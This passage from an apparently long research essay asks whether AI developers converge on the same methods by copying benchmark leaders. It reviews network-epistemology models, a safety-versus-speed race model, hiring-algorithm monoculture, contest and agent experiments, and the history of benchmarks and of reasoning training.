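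Suppose both trials go slightly badly, each with a result that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher began with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94. After seeing both results, her odds are 1.94 × 4/9 ≈ 0.86, or a probability of 46%. The others are even more doubtful, so all four now use the old treatment and nobody produces more evidence about the new one. If the new treatment is in fact better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own trial, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better and tried it again.

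Zollman then simulated larger groups that went on experimenting and updating their beliefs. In one arrangement, everyone saw everyone's results. In another, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of their two neighbours. Researchers in the ring were more likely to settle on the better method but took much longer. When Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six researchers, those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. This benefit of limited communication is now known as the Zollman effect. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results with the better method discourages only a few people, and others keep using it long enough for more evidence to arrive.

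The cascade model seems to imply the opposite, since the developers in its queue would do better if they could all see every test result. They keep receiving private results even when they ignore them, so sharing those results would correct the error. In Zollman's model, however, sharing results can persuade the last people producing evidence to stop.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests how much the Zollman effect depends on the model's parameters. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. The advantage also shrank when each researcher made more trials per round or when the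 group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in all of them. The fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the rings.

Sparse communication therefore helps only when the better method is hard to identify, which happens when the methods are nearly equal, there is little data or the group is small. These conditions mostly don't apply to techniques for raising benchmark scores, since developers can run thousands of test questions in an afternoon and a useful technique often produces an obvious gain. They apply better to methods for preventing rare disasters. Only a handful of companies train leading models, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one company's safeguards are better than another's. But this comparison is loose,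 and Rosenstock and colleagues caution that little is known about which real communities resemble which of these models.

Even without secrecy, researchers can keep a method from being abandoned. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers spend some of their time on the method they think is worse. The ring still does better than full communication when they do this rarely, but full communication does better when they do it often. A developer could do the same by funding a small team to work on a safety method that it doesn't expect to use.

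Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever sustains a range of approaches can also delay agreement on a good one. When one developer finds a safety method that plainly works, the public is better off if rivals copy it quickly.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the models so far, everyone wants the best method and loses nothing if others find it too. AI developers, however, also compete for customers and investment, and taking safety precautions can slow them down. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled this competition as a race to build a powerful AI system first, in which firms copy those that earn more.

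In the model, a firm that takes safety precautions needs *W* rounds to finish. A firm that skips them works *s* times as fast, but if it wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability *r*. The prize for winning is worth *B*. Firms also receive a small income each round, and careful ones pay a small cost, but neither matters much when the prize is large. Without these two terms, the average earnings per round in a race between two firms are as follows.

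| Race | Each safe firm earns | Each unsafe firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | *B* / 2*W* | – |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0 | (1 − *r*)*sB* / *W* |
| Both unsafe | – | (1 − *r*)*sB* / 2*W* |

In this example, *B*/*W* is 100, unsafe firms work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, and the probability of disaster (*r*) is 0.5. Two safe firms earn 50 each. If one drops its precautions, it earns 75 and the other earns nothing. If both drop them, they earn 37.5 each. Each firm earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn less when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

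Copying then spreads the unsafe approach through a larger population. From time to time, a firm compares its earnings, *f*₁, with those of another firm, *f*₂, and copies that firm's approach with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))).

Here β measures how strongly earnings influence copying and is unrelated to the β in Manski's model. When β is 0, a firm copies a rival half the time regardless of earnings, and when β is very large, it nearly always copies a rival that earns more. Suppose half of all firms are safe and each firm meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. Safe firms then earn 25 on average and unsafe firms 56.25. With β at 0.1, a safe firm that compares itself with an average unsafe firm copies it about 96% of the time, while an average unsafe firm copies an average safe one about 4% of the time.

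Firms as a group earn more by being safe when the risk of disaster, *r*, is above 1 − 1/*s*. But the unsafe approach earns more in an evenly mixed population, and so tends to take over, whenever *r* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, copying leads firms to an outcome that is worse for all of them. Above 78%, copying spreads the safe approach.

The model assumes that firms see earnings after any disaster has happened. If disasters come years later, rivals will see a fast company collecting its prize and copy it as though *r* were close to zero. The earnings also leave out harm to everyone else, so even when *r* is below 33%, the model shows only that skipping precautions is profitable for the firms, and the public might still be worse off.

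How influence is spread among firms also matters. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, modelled the race on networks where a few firms have far more connections than the rest. The conflict between what benefits each firm and what is good for all of them was much weaker in these networks. The researchers suggest that regulators could sway the whole population by targeting a few influential firms.

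In this race model, each firm is either safe or unsafe. Because the model doesn't distinguish between safety methods, it can't show whether they would become more alike. It shows only how competition might remove methods with a high safety tax.

### Sharing a better algorithm

Copying can leave competitors worse off even when what they copy is better and nobody cuts corners. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human reviewer or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either reviewer. They proved that both firms may choose the algorithm and together make worse hires than if both had kept their reviewers.

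An invented example with three applicants, one strong and two weak, shows how. A human reviewer ranks the strong applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. A coin toss decides which of two firms hires first, and the other then takes whichever remaining applicant it ranks higher. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

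| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant then falls from 40.6% to 40.0%, because the firms now share the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant last 20% of the time, and both firms then pass that person over. With separate reviewers, the first firm misses the strong applicant half the time, but the second firm's reviewer judges independently and misses them in only 37.5% of those cases, so both firms miss them 18.75% of the time.

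The loss is small and depends on the algorithm being only a little better. If it ranked the strong applicant last 15% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. Safety methods also differ from job applicants in that one developer's use of a method doesn't stop another from using it. But the loss of a second opinion may also apply to safety methods. If two developers screen their models with the same test for dangerous behaviour, the second developer will probably miss much of what the first one missed, even if the test is the best available.

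### Which model fits AI developers

None of these models can show that AI developers actually copy one another. Rosenstock and colleagues say Zollman's model is properly used to tell a "how-potentially" story, which identifies something that might happen in a real community and is worth looking for. They add that such a story deserves more attention if it still holds when the model is changed, or if there is good reason to think its conditions hold in the real world.

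Researchers could check whether some of those conditions hold for AI developers. The cascade model fits best if developers see one another's choices of safety method but not the results. Zollman's model is relevant if methods that the leading companies drop also lose funding and researchers elsewhere. The landscape simulations raise the question of whether a safety method still works when a developer moves it into a different training recipe. The race model depends on how much time a precaution takes, which companies know better than outsiders do.

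The copying rules are guesses too. Zollman's review reports that in laboratory versions of the cascade, some people trust their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should follow the crowd, and the people who choose after them benefit.

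## Experiments and programming contests

In the last section's models, the modeller decides how competitors copy one another. Experimenters have instead put people into games and contests and controlled or recorded what each person saw. People who could see both a rival's solution and its score mostly copied whoever was ahead, and their solutions grew more alike. Whether that helped the group depended largely on the problem it was solving.

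### Searching for the highest peak

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had students look for the number between 0 and 100 that earned the most points. In each of 15 rounds, a student typed a guess, received a slightly noisy score, and saw the guesses and scores of the students linked to them. Their earlier conference paper (2005) gives detailed results for 112 groups totaling 1,358 students. In some games everyone saw everyone else's guesses, while in others each student saw the guesses of only two or three people on average. The table gives the average share of students at or near the best number.

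| Who saw whom | One peak | Three peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw everyone | 82% | 53% |
| Ring with a few long shortcuts | 80% | 67% |
| Random links | 77% | 40% |
| Ring with a few short extra links | 66% | 43% |

When the scores had a single peak, every improvement led towards the best number, so a group only needed results to spread quickly. The ring with short links was slowest, and its members' guesses stayed the most spread out. With three peaks, two of them slightly too low, fully connected groups tended to rush to the first good number anyone found, which was the best one only a third of the time. Students in the ring with shortcuts formed neighbourhoods that explored different areas, and the shortcuts then carried the best discovery to everyone. But limiting what people saw did not help by itself, since the two other sparse networks did worse than the fully connected one.

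In another experiment in the 2008 article, two solutions were equally good, but members of a group still tended to choose the same one. Nothing in the problem favoured that solution, which suggests that they copied each other rather than arriving at it independently.

By contrast, Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found that better-connected groups, in which information had fewer steps to travel, scored higher. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for high payoffs. Each person saw the choices and payoffs of three others, and the researchers compared eight ways of linking them. The better-connected groups did better even on complicated maps.

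He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 of these games in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. The average distance between players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps, and each extra step was associated with a loss of 4.65 points. But the games used only eight networks, so the evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. When the researchers treated each network as one observation, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

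The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Mason and Watts never tested a group in which everyone saw everyone, the arrangement that did worse than the ring with shortcuts in the students' game. That ring also did better than the one without shortcuts, as Mason and Watts would have predicted. The random networks fit neither account, because they had the shortest paths of the three sparse arrangements and still did worst on the three-peak problem.

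The effect of fast communication also depends on how people copy. Mason and Watts's players chose a spot close to a neighbour's previous choice only 54% of the time, and they were still about ten squares apart on average in the last round. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts thought this partial, noisy copying preserved enough variety for fast communication to be useful. Simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) support that explanation. Slow networks did better when the simulated people copied the best performer they could see, and fast networks did better when they followed the majority. A leaderboard shows everyone the best performer, so it probably encourages the kind of copying that makes fast communication harmful.

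Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this kind of copying on data scientists, whose work is much closer to AI development than guessing numbers is. In 16 competitions, Brackbill and Centola randomly assigned participants to teams where information spread quickly or slowly. Participants worked on difficult statistical modelling problems and adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own. The teams where information spread slowly consistently found better solutions.

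People in these networks saw only one another's finished solutions and scores. People who also help one another with unfinished work may do better with more links. The mathematical model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) supports this. In the model, groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone. Competing AI developers see far more of one another's results than of their unfinished work.

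### Discoveries that had to be combined

A player on Mason and Watts's map could jump from any square to any other, so one lucky guess could move a whole group off a low peak. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built a game that ruled this out. Players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a virtual medicine. Some mixtures unlocked new ingredients, which led to better mixtures and further ingredients along either of two paths, A and B. A player needed the third ingredient from both paths to get any further on either one.

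The 144 participants played in groups of six for 72 turns. In twelve groups, all six players saw each other's mixtures throughout. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair, and each visit lasted three turns.

None of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient on both paths, while seven of the twelve partly separated groups did. People in both conditions copied success readily, adopting a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. In a fully connected group, this copying soon put all six players on the same path. These groups were ahead early on, but on average they made no better medicine after 35 turns, and switching to the other path then looked like a step backwards.

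Separation did not always preserve variety. In three of the five partly separated groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but the weaker pair saw a better medicine during a visit and gave up its own.

Safety research resembles this game more than it resembles the map. A developer that loses confidence in RLHF cannot quickly switch to a mature version of debate, because nobody has done the years of work needed to produce one. But Derex and Boyd designed their game so that the best solution required combining two lines of work. The game shows how valuable separation can be in such cases, but not how often real safety problems are like that.

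### Competition before judges

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment in which stronger competition made people's artworks more innovative and more varied. The 144 participants produced artworks and reviewed one another's submissions. In *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation, Balietti calls the game a simplified version of scientific publishing. Competition also made the reviews less fair, because participants marked down their rivals. The added variety did not make the exhibited art better, and Balietti said that "more diverse does not mean better" in comments to Times Higher Education.

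Human judges may have given people a reason to stand out, as at Eurovision, but most AI benchmarks give no such reason. Some leaderboards rank models by people's preferences, but this may not reward difference either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reviews earlier theoretical work suggesting that ranking by simple win rate can make competitors more alike, while other ways of weighting wins encourage them to specialise.

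*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (2026) argues that academic reviewers discourage originality by rewarding work that fits prevailing assumptions, and that contests scored on successful predictions would help researchers find better strategies faster. On that view, a good benchmark frees a field from the tastes of its senior members, and the resulting convergence is an improvement.

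### One problem with open and closed code

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested what happens when competitors can see the leader's method as well as rank. They divided 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, into three groups of equal size and similar skill, and gave them two weeks to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments in a large set of genetic sequences. The problem was a real one supplied by researchers at Harvard Medical School.

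In the closed group, people could see everyone's scores and ranks but no one else's code. In the open group, they could also read and reuse every program as soon as someone submitted it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Three experts then recorded which of ten techniques each program used, and counted each distinct combination as one approach.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
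|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

All three groups had a leaderboard, so the leaderboard alone cannot explain why the open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed one. The groups differed in their access to the code. AI developers see only part of their rivals' methods, so they are somewhere between the open and closed groups.

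Part of the drop in variety came from the open group submitting fewer than a third as many programs as the closed group, since fewer attempts usually cover fewer approaches. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each approach's share of the programs, depends much less on how many programs there were. It was 0.149 in the open group and 0.099 in the closed one, which is about what it would be if the open group had used seven approaches equally often and the closed group ten. So people in the open group did converge, though less sharply than the raw counts suggest.

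The open group converged on good approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the approaches by the best score anyone achieved with each, and every program in the open group used one from the top half. The open group also produced the best program overall, though its members worked about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the closed group. For this problem, copying mostly removed approaches that were not worth keeping.

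Contestants in the open group may have put in less effort because they had less to gain. Half the group's prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, which cut the top weekly prize from $500 to $250. Contestants also had less reason to work out something new if rivals could take it within minutes. AI developers' secrecy may therefore slow down copying and also give them a reason to look for methods of their own.

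Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one group under each condition to keep the groups large. One strong early submission could therefore have determined the approach of the entire open group. The mixed group fell between the other two on most measures, which makes a fluke less likely, but Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that open contests generally produce better solutions.

### Small changes and large departures

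The software company MathWorks ran week-long contests for users of its programming language, MATLAB, in which all code and scores were public for most or all of the week. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19 of these contests, held between 1998 and 2012. They drew 47,967 entries in total and about 120 participants each. The problems were too hard for any program to solve perfectly in the time available, so entries could always be improved. Winners received little more than a T-shirt and the admiration of other programmers.

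To measure copying, Miu and colleagues took twice the number of lines two entries shared and divided it by their combined length. Two programs of 100 lines with 90 in common would score 0.9. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 when compared with the entry leading at the time. In the 13 later contests, the organisers hid rivals' entries for the first two days. Most entries from those days had little code in common, so the problem itself did not call for particular code. People began writing similar programs once they could read the leader's.

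Miu and colleagues call a small change to the leading program a tweak and an entry that differs greatly from it a leap. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among the roughly 6% of entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to produce a new leader. Leaps mostly failed, often badly, because a new program had to beat one that dozens of people had already improved.

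When a leap did succeed, it improved the score by an average of 0.0033 on a scale that Miu and colleagues standardised across contests, compared with 0.0003 for a successful tweak. There were 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap, and together they gained about 0.0048. Leaps therefore produced roughly two-fifths of all improvement in the leading score, although they made up only one in 17 of the entries that took the lead. If contestants had only copied and tweaked, they would have lost that share, and probably also many of the later tweaks that improved on the leaps.

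Variety fell steadily as the contests went on. Miu and colleagues divided each contest's entries into a hundred batches in order of submission and counted the distinct lines of code in each batch. They estimate that the count fell by about 14% with each successive tenth of the entries, or roughly three-quarters over a whole contest. Meanwhile, the best program at the end scored on average 40 times better than the first one.

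The programs became more alike partly because each one contained more people's ideas. The average entry included lines that first appeared in 49 different earlier entries, and the entries that took the lead drew on the work of 19 contestants on average. Similarly, in the future where developers A, B and C pool their methods, their systems become more alike as each one combines more methods.

The drawback, according to Miu and colleagues, is that a promising new idea tends to be neglected unless it immediately takes the lead. Contestants stayed with the current program partly because so much work had gone into it, and they did not necessarily reach the best possible solution. No one knows how much better they could have done, because nobody ran the same contests with the code hidden throughout.

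Blind copying made sense for most contestants, since the leading program contained the best ideas so far. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes a contest with a €25,000 prize for the best learning strategy in a simulated world where products could be improved over time. Strategies that copied without much judgement did well, and behaviour became uniform as a result. In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), however, Miu, Gulley and colleagues credit most of the progress in the MATLAB contests to contestants who switched between copying and trying new ideas. They also found that prestige helped determine whose ideas spread. If that holds among AI developers, a safety method could spread because a respected company uses it, even without a good benchmark score.

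### AI agents in the same games

He and colleagues repeated the Mason and Watts game with groups of 16 AI agents. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 OpenAI model well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment used new maps and the same eight networks, with 480 games for each version of the agents.

The agents behaved alike before they had seen anything to copy, choosing the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves. They converged independently because all sixteen were copies of one model with the same instructions. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network made a difference of less than three points. Developers whose researchers consult the same few AI models could converge in a similar way without looking at one another's work.

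He and colleagues counted a move as copying if it landed within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, the standard agents copied 77% of the time, the agents with random starts 86%, and the human players 54%. By the last round, the agents were two or three squares apart on average.

But the measure does not isolate imitation. He and colleagues also tested two statistical search programs, which estimated the shape of the map from all the results they could see and then picked the most promising square. These programs had no rule for imitating anyone, yet they "copied" about 75% of the time because the evidence led them to the same area. They also ended up as close together as the AI agents, but this did no harm to groups that had searched well first. The programs found the peak, or came within a point of its payoff, in at least 91% of games, compared with 62 to 76%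 for the AI agents with random starts, depending on how complicated the maps were, and 25 to 54% for the standard agents.

*CSP* (2025) simulates ranking contests in which AI agents revise documents to move them up a ranking. How much the agents imitated one another depended on the model, and agents built on Google's Gemma produced less varied documents than those built on Meta's Llama. Telling the agents not to copy mostly lowered the documents' quality and relevance. Forbidding imitation may therefore preserve variety by making people ignore good ideas.

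*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a leaderboard contest for AI agents that must deal with others whose interests partly conflict with their own. Teams regularly studied the top-ranked agents and adjusted their own strategies to match emerging trends. They could not see rivals' code, so many tried to guess tactics from the agents' names, and a few teams chose obscure names to prevent this. This is direct evidence of step 1 among people who build AI systems, but the paper describes what teams did only in general terms and does not measure whether their agents became more alike.

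### Goals outside the score

Together, these studies are strong evidence that people copy a leader when they can see the leader's score and method, and good evidence that their solutions to the scored problem then become less varied. Copying was much easier for the participants than it is for AI developers. A MATLAB contestant could take the leader's program with a few clicks and submit a new version minutes later, but a developer may spend months and a lot of money finding out whether a rival's technique works in its own models.

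There is a larger gap between the first and second halves of step 2. The contestants' solutions became more alike, but those solutions were what they were trying to improve. None of them had to pursue a high score while also protecting something the score didn't measure.

The MATLAB contests had the nearest thing to a safety rule. The organisers did not want an entry to jam the computer that ran it, so they counted speed and simplicity towards the score and disqualified programs that were too long or too slow. Anyone who copied the leader therefore copied a program that obeyed these limits. Mathematics and coding benchmarks have no comparable safety requirement. Rivals who copied the leading model's entire recipe would also adopt its safety methods, but if they copied only the parts that raise the score, their safety methods could stay as varied as before.

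Researchers could find out which of these happens by changing Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment slightly. Contestants would write programs that must protect private data in the files they read, but the leaderboard would show only speed and accuracy. The organisers would test the protections after the contest. If contestants who could read one another's code ended up with fewer kinds of protection than those who saw only the ranks, copying to raise scores would have made the protections more alike, even though the scores did not measure them. The organisers could then try the same attacks on every program to see how many programs failed against the same ones.

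## What the history of AI research shows about copying benchmark winners

The MATLAB contests lasted a week each, but AI researchers have competed for scores on shared tasks since 1987, so we can follow what became of the methods that lost. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history from 45 interviews, archives and a count of 90,000 research papers. They conclude that benchmarks prepared the way for a monoculture in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger neural networks. Their evidence that the field narrowed is good, but it is harder to say how much of the narrowing came from copying winners, because the winning method also gained the most from faster computers.

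### Rival schools without a score

AI research began in the 1950s as a set of rival schools. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, at Carnegie Mellon, imitated how people solve problems. John McCarthy, at Stanford, relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many specialised modules. Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, worked on neural networks, systems of simple connected units that are loosely modelled on brain cells and learn from examples.

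The schools had no agreed way to resolve their disagreements. They demonstrated their programs on small puzzles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers judged progress partly by how nervous speakers looked.

This left room for many methods but did not protect them. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that Rosenblatt's simple networks could not solve a whole class of problems. This famous proof and a leading rival's scathing verdict were enough to put neural networks out of favour until the late 1980s, with no benchmark involved.

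By the late 1980s, the schools had promised far more than they could deliver, and funding collapsed. Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, had proposed a different arrangement in 1985. Researchers would compete for the highest accuracy on unseen data, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. DARPA wanted competitors to copy the leader, so it offered them both a leaderboard and the leader's methods, much like the open group in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment.

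The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which estimates the most probable words behind a stretch of sound. BBN's model won narrowly that year and by a wide margin the next, after five more teams had joined. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", so the first effect of benchmarks was to revive an unfashionable method.

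The field did not narrow immediately after that contest. For about 25 years, several families of methods were popular at different times, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Data were scarce and computers slow, so the families were about equally accurate, and researchers chose between them for other reasons. Decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Journals also expected plots of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Scored competition alone can't have caused the later narrowing, since researchers had competed on scores for so long while still using a variety of methods.

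### Deep learning after 2012

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. AlexNet was an example of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and its design closely resembled a network from 1989. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) instead of about 10,000, which was practical because its makers trained it on graphics cards.

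To find out what happened to the alternatives, Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. They then used a statistical program to estimate how fast papers on each approach were coming out and when that rate changed. The rate for deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

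The other approaches shrank only as a share of the field, although Koch and Peterson describe them as having "effectively faded away". Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them on support vector machines. If it grows to 4,000 papers and still publishes 200 on that method, the method's share falls from 20% to 5%, though as many people as before may be working on it. If the goal is to keep alternatives available, this is a much smaller loss than if the 200 papers had disappeared. Keyword counts also group very different neural networks under one heading, so they can't show whether variety within deep learning grew while variety outside it stagnated.

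The interviews help to explain why so few researchers tried other approaches. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power "the path of least resistance", since it guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, then at Google, expected researchers to develop new directions only when the current approach stopped producing progress. A vice-president at Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, said everyone used the same modelling technology but different data. Koch and Peterson add that when journals and conferences judge a paper by whether it beats the best existing score, the safest career choice is to start from the current winner and change it slightly. Contestants in the MATLAB contests also made small changes to the current winner.

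Manski recommends asking people for their reasons, but the interviewees' reasons are only partly about imitation. A company that had never seen a rival's results would still find the Apple scientist's argument convincing if its own experiments showed the same steady gains. The 45 interviewees were also not a random sample, and they included prominent critics of deep learning.

Hardware is the main rival explanation. Koch and Peterson say other families of methods could not exploit graphics cards or huge datasets nearly as well, so a researcher working alone with the same equipment might well have ended up with deep learning too. The timing suggests that the contest also mattered. Andrew Ng and his students had shown by 2009 that graphics cards greatly speed up neural network training, but papers on deep learning surged only after AlexNet's public win. The win may have started a fashion, or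 it may have been the first evidence strong enough to convince a sensible sceptic, in which case researchers copied AlexNet because they had learned how well it worked.

Corporate investment then reinforced the choice. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, Facebook set up its own laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2022, by Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies with large stores of data and computing power had good reason to prefer a method that used both.

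### Narrower topics and worn-out tests

Koch and Peterson also cite a 2021 study by Koch and others, which found that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses. So a small group of institutions in effect decides what counts as winning. This makes convergence more likely even if nobody copies anyone else's methods, because everyone is working on the same few problems.

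Research topics also seem to have stopped diversifying. A 2020 study by Klinger and others, cited in the ICML paper *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), found that the thematic diversity of AI research had stagnated. It also found that work involving private companies was less diverse than academic work but more influential. Like the flat counts of papers, the stagnation doesn't show a decline. But the field was growing fast, and one might have expected so many new researchers to bring new topics.

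Lotfi and colleagues also cite newer, less direct evidence. Hao and others (2026) examined 41 million papers and found that AI tools increase individual researchers' output but narrow the range of topics they study as a group. This finding covers scientists in any field who use AI. But AI now does a growing share of the leading AI developers' own research, so these developers may converge as the identical AI agents on the map did.

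Akhtar and others (2026) studied sixty benchmarks for language models and found that leading models now usually score close to the maximum, after which researchers build a new benchmark. This rapid turnover should protect variety a little, since a trick that works on one test may not help on the next, but it won't if the same general method wins on every new test.

### How training for reasoning spread

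The most recent technique to spread among the leading developers is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and then make it useful in later stages known as post-training. In training for reasoning, the model writes out its working before it answers, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of working that led to a right answer. Unlike RLHF, this needs no human raters when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many popular benchmarks consist of such questions, so the technique was well suited to raising scores.

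OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about the model's training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, and Google previewed one in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3, both with reasoning modes, followed in February.

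Five developers had adopted much the same idea within about five months. The dates are almost too close together for simple copying, even though the pattern looks like herding. Two months is very little time to design and train such a model, so DeepSeek was probably already working on something similar. Anthropic's release came only weeks after R1's and can hardly have depended on DeepSeek's paper. Most likely, several companies were already exploring the idea and learned from o1's scores that it deserved much more investment. Rivals can learn from a leaderboard that an approach works long before they learn how to build it, and in this case everyone else got the method from DeepSeek's R1 paper.

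The technique was worth copying, at least as a way of raising scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The timing matches only loosely, since Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use the reasoning model o1.

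Developers did not become identical, however. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months got its improvements from post-training alone. Google, Anthropic and xAI also gained significantly from better pretraining. SemiAnalysis attributes this difference to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed. If so, OpenAI differed from its rivals because of an engineering setback rather than a choice of strategy, and the difference shrank once its engineers solved the problem.

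Pretraining has since made a comeback at OpenAI. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has advanced quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had argued that AI companies talked up reinforcement learning while playing down the end of an era of larger and larger pretraining runs, but its claim that the era had ended now looks premature.

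Some well-known researchers are now pursuing other approaches. Chollet co-founded Ndea in early 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that solve a task. Yann LeCun, the first head of Facebook's AI laboratory, announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change instead of which word comes next. Both men still use neural networks, so they have moved away from the standard language model more than from deep learning. Their companies broaden the range of research, but the general-purpose models that most people use still come from developers following the common recipe.

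### Private tests behind a leaderboard

Copying the leader makes sense only if the leader is really ahead. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that undisclosed private testing had helped a handful of companies in leaderboard rankings. A company that can privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result will look better than it is.

Suppose a company privately tests ten versions of equal quality, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level. A rival that submits one equally good model will on average score at its true level, so it will seem to be about 15 points behind. The rival may then study the leader's model to explain a gap that came from luck, and copy whatever was distinctive about the luckiest version.

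This is a severe form of Alchian's problem of the winning formula, because the success may not be real. Large companies can more easily afford to test a borrowed technique on their own models than small ones can.

### Ideas that prove useful late

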